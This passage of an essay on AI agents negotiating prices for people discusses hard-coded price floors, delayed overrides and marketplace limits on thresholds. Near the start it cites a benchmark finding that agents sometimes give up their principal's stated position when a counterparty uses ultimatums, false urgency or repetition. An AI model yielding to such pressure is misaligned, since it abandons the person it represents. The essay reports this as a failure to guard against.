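An agent without a fixed rule may not protect its principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of agents' loyalty, counts "capitulation" as a separate type of failure, in which an agent abandons its principal's stated position in response to ultimatums, false urgency or repetition. An agent can keep all her secrets and still give way on price. It may not make up for her inexperience either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues in which different people wrote instructions for the same model,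 and the results amplified the differences between those people. A rule in code holds as firmly for a timid seller with a cheap model as for an expert with the best one.

If the buyer puts pressure only on the agent, a private price floor is enough, like the limits that Stephenson and colleagues used to contain agents' mistakes. The case for real commitment is stronger when the buyer can call the seller directly. If he knows that she can't lower the price, he has no reason to pressure her.

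A delayed override would give her much of this protection while still letting her correct a mistake. She could lower the threshold whenever she liked, but the change would take effect only after 24 hours, which would give her time to recover from a hard sell or ask a friend. This is enough if she only wants protection, but it would not win her much more than ordinary bargaining would, because a patient buyer could wait the day.

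Choosing the threshold is the harder problem, because an inexperienced seller is more likely to misjudge the market and a rigid rule makes her mistake more expensive. A marketplace could suggest a modest default based on recent sales. She will also deal with firms that have the same tools and better information, so if everyone can set thresholds, she may face more of them than she uses.

### One principal's interest and everyone's

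Each principal would like to be the only one who can commit. But if both can, deadlocks may leave each with less than half of what it would get by haggling.

The group gains nothing even if clashes never happen. Suppose a person buys and sells often, and only she commits in half of her deals, while only the other side commits in the rest. She gains $35 per deal in the first half and $5 in the second. That averages $20, the same as haggling, but she has also paid for the enclaves. She might sensibly vote for a rule against aggressive thresholds and still load one for her next sale if the vote failed.

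People who always take the same side have different interests. A shop is almost never a buyer in its own market, so it would like sellers to be able to commit and customers not to. Large companies that already benefit from firm prices will probably oppose any proposal to limit thresholds.

*Multi-Agent Risks* suggests that reputation systems could build trust with less risk of abuse than commitment devices. Someone can still build a reputation for carrying out threats that harm their own interests, but they have to accept that harm and escape punishment for the threats. A reputation system would help the two firms more than the house seller, who has no later sales to protect.

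Limiting how extreme thresholds can be could help both the group and its weaker members. A seller's floor of $75 and a buyer's cap of $85 protect each side from a bad bargain and leave $10 of room for a deal. Competition between the two sides tends to push such mild thresholds towards extremes, so a marketplace would have to set the limits itself. It could do this fairly well for a common bicycle model with hundreds of recent sales, but it would have much less sales data for a house or for a part that only one factory uses.
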